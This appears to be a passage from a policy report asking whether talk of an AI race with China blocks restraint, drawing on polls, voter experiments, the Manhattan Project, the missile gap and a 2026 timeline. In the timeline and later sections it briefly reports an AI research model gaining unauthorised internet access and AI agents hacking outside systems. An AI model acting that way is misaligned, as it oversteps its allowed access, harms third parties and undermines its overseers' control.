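| Electricity | Use soars at a few sites that serve no customers | Growth follows the demand for ordinary services |
| State plans | Superintelligence becomes a target with a date and a budget | Targets remain about adoption |

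Most of these signs could mislead taken alone. American companies stopped publishing their best methods for commercial reasons, and Chinese ones might do the same once they have more paying customers. A state plan can leave out whatever the state wants to hide. A concentration of chips would be a more reliable sign, especially if the country's best researchers stopped publishing at the same time.

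None of these signs would show whether China would continue alone. The test is what Chinese companies do if American ones slow down for several months. If the Chinese companies keep releasing better models at the same rate, Graylin is wrong and the fear that China would continue alone is justified. If their progress also slows, they were probably relying on American models more than they admitted, or Beijing has decided to wait.

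## Whether talk of prizes and rivals changes decisions

American officials may refuse to slow down because they believe China is racing, whether or not it is. They may also cite China to justify something they already wanted to do. The theory that promises of AI drive the race is right only if talk of prizes and rivals changes at least some decisions. The best test is to compare what people decide after hearing such talk with what they decide without it, which researchers can do with voters but not with presidents.

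### Experiments on voters

Few researchers have tried it, and the closest match dates from 2019. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a report on American attitudes to AI, told everyone in the experiment that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The other three each read a short news article:

- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior national security official.
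- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some US advantages.

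The article about staying ahead barely changed either answer. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but average agreement was already weak, so the change may be small. It was also the only clear effect among six comparisons, and Hawking's version of the same warning had no clear effect.

Even the comparison group had just read that a race was beginning, so the experiment tested what an official's advice adds to the race narrative and can't show whether the narrative itself has an effect. The groups were also fairly small. The report's Appendix C gives a sample of 2,000, or about 500 in each group if they were equal. On a yes-or-no question, groups of that size can reliably reveal a difference of about nine percentage points. The experiment would probably have missed a difference of five points, which could decide an election and would take nearly 1,600 people in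 each group to detect reliably.

There is better evidence that promised benefits weaken support for restraint. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that presented AI's effects on the environment to 2,142 Americans as either good or bad. The good news made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more willing to subsidize the adoption of AI. An end to disease is a much bigger promise than cleaner energy, so it might have a bigger effect, or people might not believe it. The experiment also doesn't show how long the effect lasts once people hear from the other side.

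In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked almost 6,200 Americans whether they agreed with statements by well-known people, without naming the speakers. Among the optimistic statements, Altman's that AI could speed up science and greatly improve lives had the most support, with 38% agreeing and 18% disagreeing. For David Sacks's call to do everything possible to help American companies win, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed. For Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a "moral obligation", 32% agreed and 31% disagreed. More people, 60%, agreed with Pope Leo's request that builders of AI "cultivate moral discernment", though that is probably harder to disagree with.

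These figures show which statements people agree with, but those who agreed with Sacks may have held that view for years. Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment that randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI. Voters of both parties favored candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republicans nationally were about neutral on candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws, and Republicans in the mostly Republican states that the survey covered in depth were more hostile. But no candidate gave a reason for their position. Adding "because otherwise China will win" to half of the questions would have tested the race narrative directly.

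The survey came from the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against limits on state AI laws. Campaigners on both sides now test their messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August whose members used dials to react to what they heard. The argument for guardrails that worked with both conservatives and liberals began with jobs, data centers and harm to children, then turned to the agents that hacked other systems, and only then to catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to show how many people would change their minds.

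### What people say when slowing has a price

Polls can't isolate the effect of an argument, but they can show how much support for slowing AI an argument could reduce. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans held that view in late September 2026, including 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. The pollsters interviewed 2,140 people about ten days after President Trump called fears of AI a hoax. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten people in the same poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

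Other pollsters got similar answers that month. More than half of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said slowing AI would be good, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

Support for slowing AI development becomes less certain when pollsters mention that it could mean falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

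But *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters polled in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. Even among Republicans, more wanted regulation than opposed it. The results may differ because Politico asked about slowing down, while Swartz's firm, Change Research, asked about rules, which sound like a smaller sacrifice. If so, mentioning a rival weakens support for a slowdown more than support for safety tests. The two polls differed in other ways too, so this is only a guess at what a proper experiment would find.

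The share of Americans who consider AI leadership important also depends on the cutoff the pollster uses. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) bases its title partly on the 72% who rated American leadership at least 6 out of 10 in importance, a low threshold for "crucial". In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% called it extremely or very important and another 34% called it somewhat important. Most Americans seem to want their country to lead, but many don't feel strongly about it.

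People on both sides of the supposed race want AI regulated. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares seven countries and finds that agreement that AI requires regulation is highest in China, Britain and the United States. Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticize something their government already does, but these results give no sign that the Chinese public wants speed regardless of the consequences.

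### Why officials may differ from voters

Race talk may work better on policymakers than on voters. Samm Sacks, the researcher who was in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, told Transformer that it is an "open secret" in Washington that you can get anything done by attaching the word China. A story carried by ArcaMax quotes a critic who accepts that the competition is real but says people use it "to unlock" other policies, such as overriding state laws and building faster. Representative Brett Guthrie even made a similar argument about China at a hearing on broadband permits.

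Republicans wanted quicker permits long before anyone worried about Chinese AI, so the broadband example suggests that people often use talk of prizes and rivals to support decisions they have already made. Such talk doesn't always work. Supporters of a ban on state AI laws, including Senator Ted Cruz, argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the budget bill. Toscano and Stone count a second failure in Congress later that year, after which Trump used an executive order to pursue much the same goal, which he could do in part without Congress.

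Fear of falling behind may loosen rules in China as well. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that lenient regulation may give Chinese AI companies a short-term advantage over Western ones. If each government uses the other's leniency to justify its own, both can end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen alone. But a government that mainly wanted economic growth might also regulate its AI companies lightly, with no rival in mind.

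### The atomic bomb after Germany

Two episodes from the history of nuclear weapons show what happened when a feared rival turned out to be weaker than people thought. The first is the Manhattan Project, which began partly out of fear of a German bomb. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that the fear was unfounded. Germany surrendered the following May.

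The Manhattan Project sped up after Germany surrendered. It tested a bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, later testified that his staff never worked harder to speed things up than between the surrender and the bombings.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project. In a 1985 essay, "Leaving the Bomb Project", he explained why others had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but were afraid of damaging their careers.

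The US needed a German rival to start the Manhattan Project, but not to continue it. By the time Germany was no longer a competitor, the government had spent most of two billion dollars and hired more than 100,000 people. If AI is similar, proof that China isn't racing would do little to slow American companies, which would still have investors to repay and researchers who want to see what the next model can do.

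But the United States was still at war in 1945. American officials had discussed using the bomb against Japan since 1943, so they still had an enemy once Germany was no longer one, and the example can't show what they would have done in peacetime. The project was also secret, so there was no public story of a race to correct, and few of the people working on the bomb learned what the mission had found in Strasbourg.

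### The missile gap

Talk of a missile race was very public in the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans came to believe it was also far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In 1958, American intelligence thought the Soviets might have 500 long-range missiles within about four years. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign.

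The missile gap was in America's favor. In September 1961, American intelligence used photographs from the first spy satellites to estimate that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers. Kennedy's government still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. According to Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who worked in the White House, some of the staff there thought the plans included more missiles than the country needed, but the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, doubted that Congress would accept fewer.

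This is stronger evidence for the critics than the Manhattan Project is. A false story about a rival helped create political pressure for more weapons that outlasted the story itself. The buildup also gave the Soviets good reason to fear they were behind, which was probably one of Khrushchev's motives for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962. Kennedy would have wanted more missiles anyway, partly because the older ones were easy to destroy on the ground, so nobody can say how many of the thousand missiles were due to the false alarm.

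President Eisenhower largely resisted the same story about a missile gap. Secret flights over the Soviet Union had given him reason to doubt it. He expanded the missile program but refused much of what his critics demanded. A leader who had good information and was reluctant to spend could withstand a popular race narrative for several years.

Americans may now believe in an AI gap, with China ahead. In Pew Research Center's poll, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was, although the best Chinese models are months behind. This false belief could last longer than belief in the missile gap did, because satellite photographs, which can be used to count missile launchers, can't show what an AI model is able to do. Unlike missiles, though, AI earns money from customers, so the companies building it would have a strong reason to continue even if every American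 knew who was ahead.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

In 2026 the most prominent call for restraint came from inside the industry, at a time when the race narrative was at its loudest. The main events were these:

- **July:** More than 1,100 workers from nearly a dozen AI companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Meta, asked the United States to support international tools for deliberately pacing AI. eMarketer's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception* describes the petition.
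- **August 18:** OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.
- **Early September:** Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and other company heads made similar appeals.
- **September 13 and 14:** Trump called people who wanted to slow AI a negative force, and the next day described the fear of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX".
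- **September 20:** OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on October 1.
- **Later in September:** Trump received President Xi at the White House.
- **September 29:** Six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House.
- **Early November:** Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they didn't leave the United States far behind China.
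- **November 19:** Trump told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

China was one of several arguments Trump made in his September posts. He wrote that Xi had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, but Stan (2026) points out in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Trump didn't say where. Trump also called AI and data centers the greatest engine of economic development in history, and asked why the leaders of an industry would want rules that could bankrupt them. Vice President Vance and House Speaker Johnson, who ruled out a moratorium, sided with him. The same month, Treasury Secretary Bessent warned that nothing else would matter if China pulled away.

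Two weeks later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, a single page that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. As Basu reports, Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It mentions future laws only vaguely. Amodei described it as "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility.

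### Where race talk may have blocked restraint

Federal limits on the speed of AI development are the clearest case of restraint that people sought but didn't get. Amodei, the petitioners and most of the public wanted some kind of slowdown, but the president rejected it and warned that America would lose its lead.

But Trump had other reasons, any of which might have been enough. If the danger is a hoax, slowing down gains nothing, with or without a rival. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) lists other things about AI that appeal to Trump, including new data centers and power plants, a booming stock market, the attention of technology executives, and the chance to defy experts. Trump had come to see the boom as his own and the warnings as an attempt to deny him his place in history. His government had long opposed AI regulation, and he has cut rules in industries where nobody talks of a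 race with China.

The race argument may have mattered more for keeping his supporters united. Just over half of Republicans in Labow's figures thought AI was moving too fast, so many of them might have sided with Amodei. A similar share in Pew's figures said it was extremely or very important for America to lead. Some people must hold both views, and a warning about China gives them a reason to accept a pace they dislike.

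Trump's early November remark is better evidence for the critics than the September posts. He no longer dismissed guardrails, but he attached a condition about China, according to the Reuters story "Trump says AI risks can be managed". Someone who sees no danger doesn't need a rival as a reason to reject a slowdown, but if someone accepts that guardrails may be useful and won't give up the lead for them, the rival limits how strict those guardrails can be.

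The change of tone also came around the midterm elections of November 3. Two thirds of Americans had disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails, and that more voters trusted the Democrats on AI than the Republicans, 42% to 29%. In Labow's figures, the Democrats led by only 23% to 21%, and 39% of people trusted neither party. Still, a president whose party was behind had good reason to sound more careful. He opposed robust regulation again on November 19, which would fit an election motive, but he was speaking to a different audience, and two remarks are limited evidence.

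### Where restraint came anyway

OpenAI paused its most important work in September, six days after the hoax posts. A leading American company would hardly have done that if race talk made restraint impossible. It paused because a model had got somewhere it wasn't supposed to be. In its November statement "Managing frontier AI risk", OpenAI said it now trained frontier models without live internet access.

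But the pause lasted 11 days, which is about an eighth of the American lead if China is three months behind and about a sixteenth if it is six months behind. Continuing might also have hurt OpenAI more than stopping did, because an escaped model can bring lawsuits and frighten customers. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The restraint therefore came more from an embarrassing failure than from warnings of one.

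A company that plans to raise large sums has reason both to hurry and to avoid a scandal. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic described how it could reach a value of more than $2 trillion and warned of catastrophic risks to humanity.

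The accord is a weaker example of restraint because Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators. It did get four other companies to sign a similar commitment, and talk of a race didn't prevent that, perhaps because the accord required so little.

Bessent also announced his dialogue with Beijing only two months after that September warning, so believing in a race evidently didn't stop him from talking to the rival.

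All of these cases led only to restraint that demanded little, and none led to restraint that might have lost the United States its lead. We would expect this if officials took the race seriously, but also if they cared mainly about the economy, because an 11-day pause and a page of promises don't threaten the economy either.

Amodei's December proposal could help separate the two explanations, because he would support a pause if China verifiably froze its own development too. An official who opposes slowing down only because China would carry on should welcome that offer, or at least try to find out whether China would accept it. Officials who reject it without trying to find out probably had other reasons for opposing a pause.
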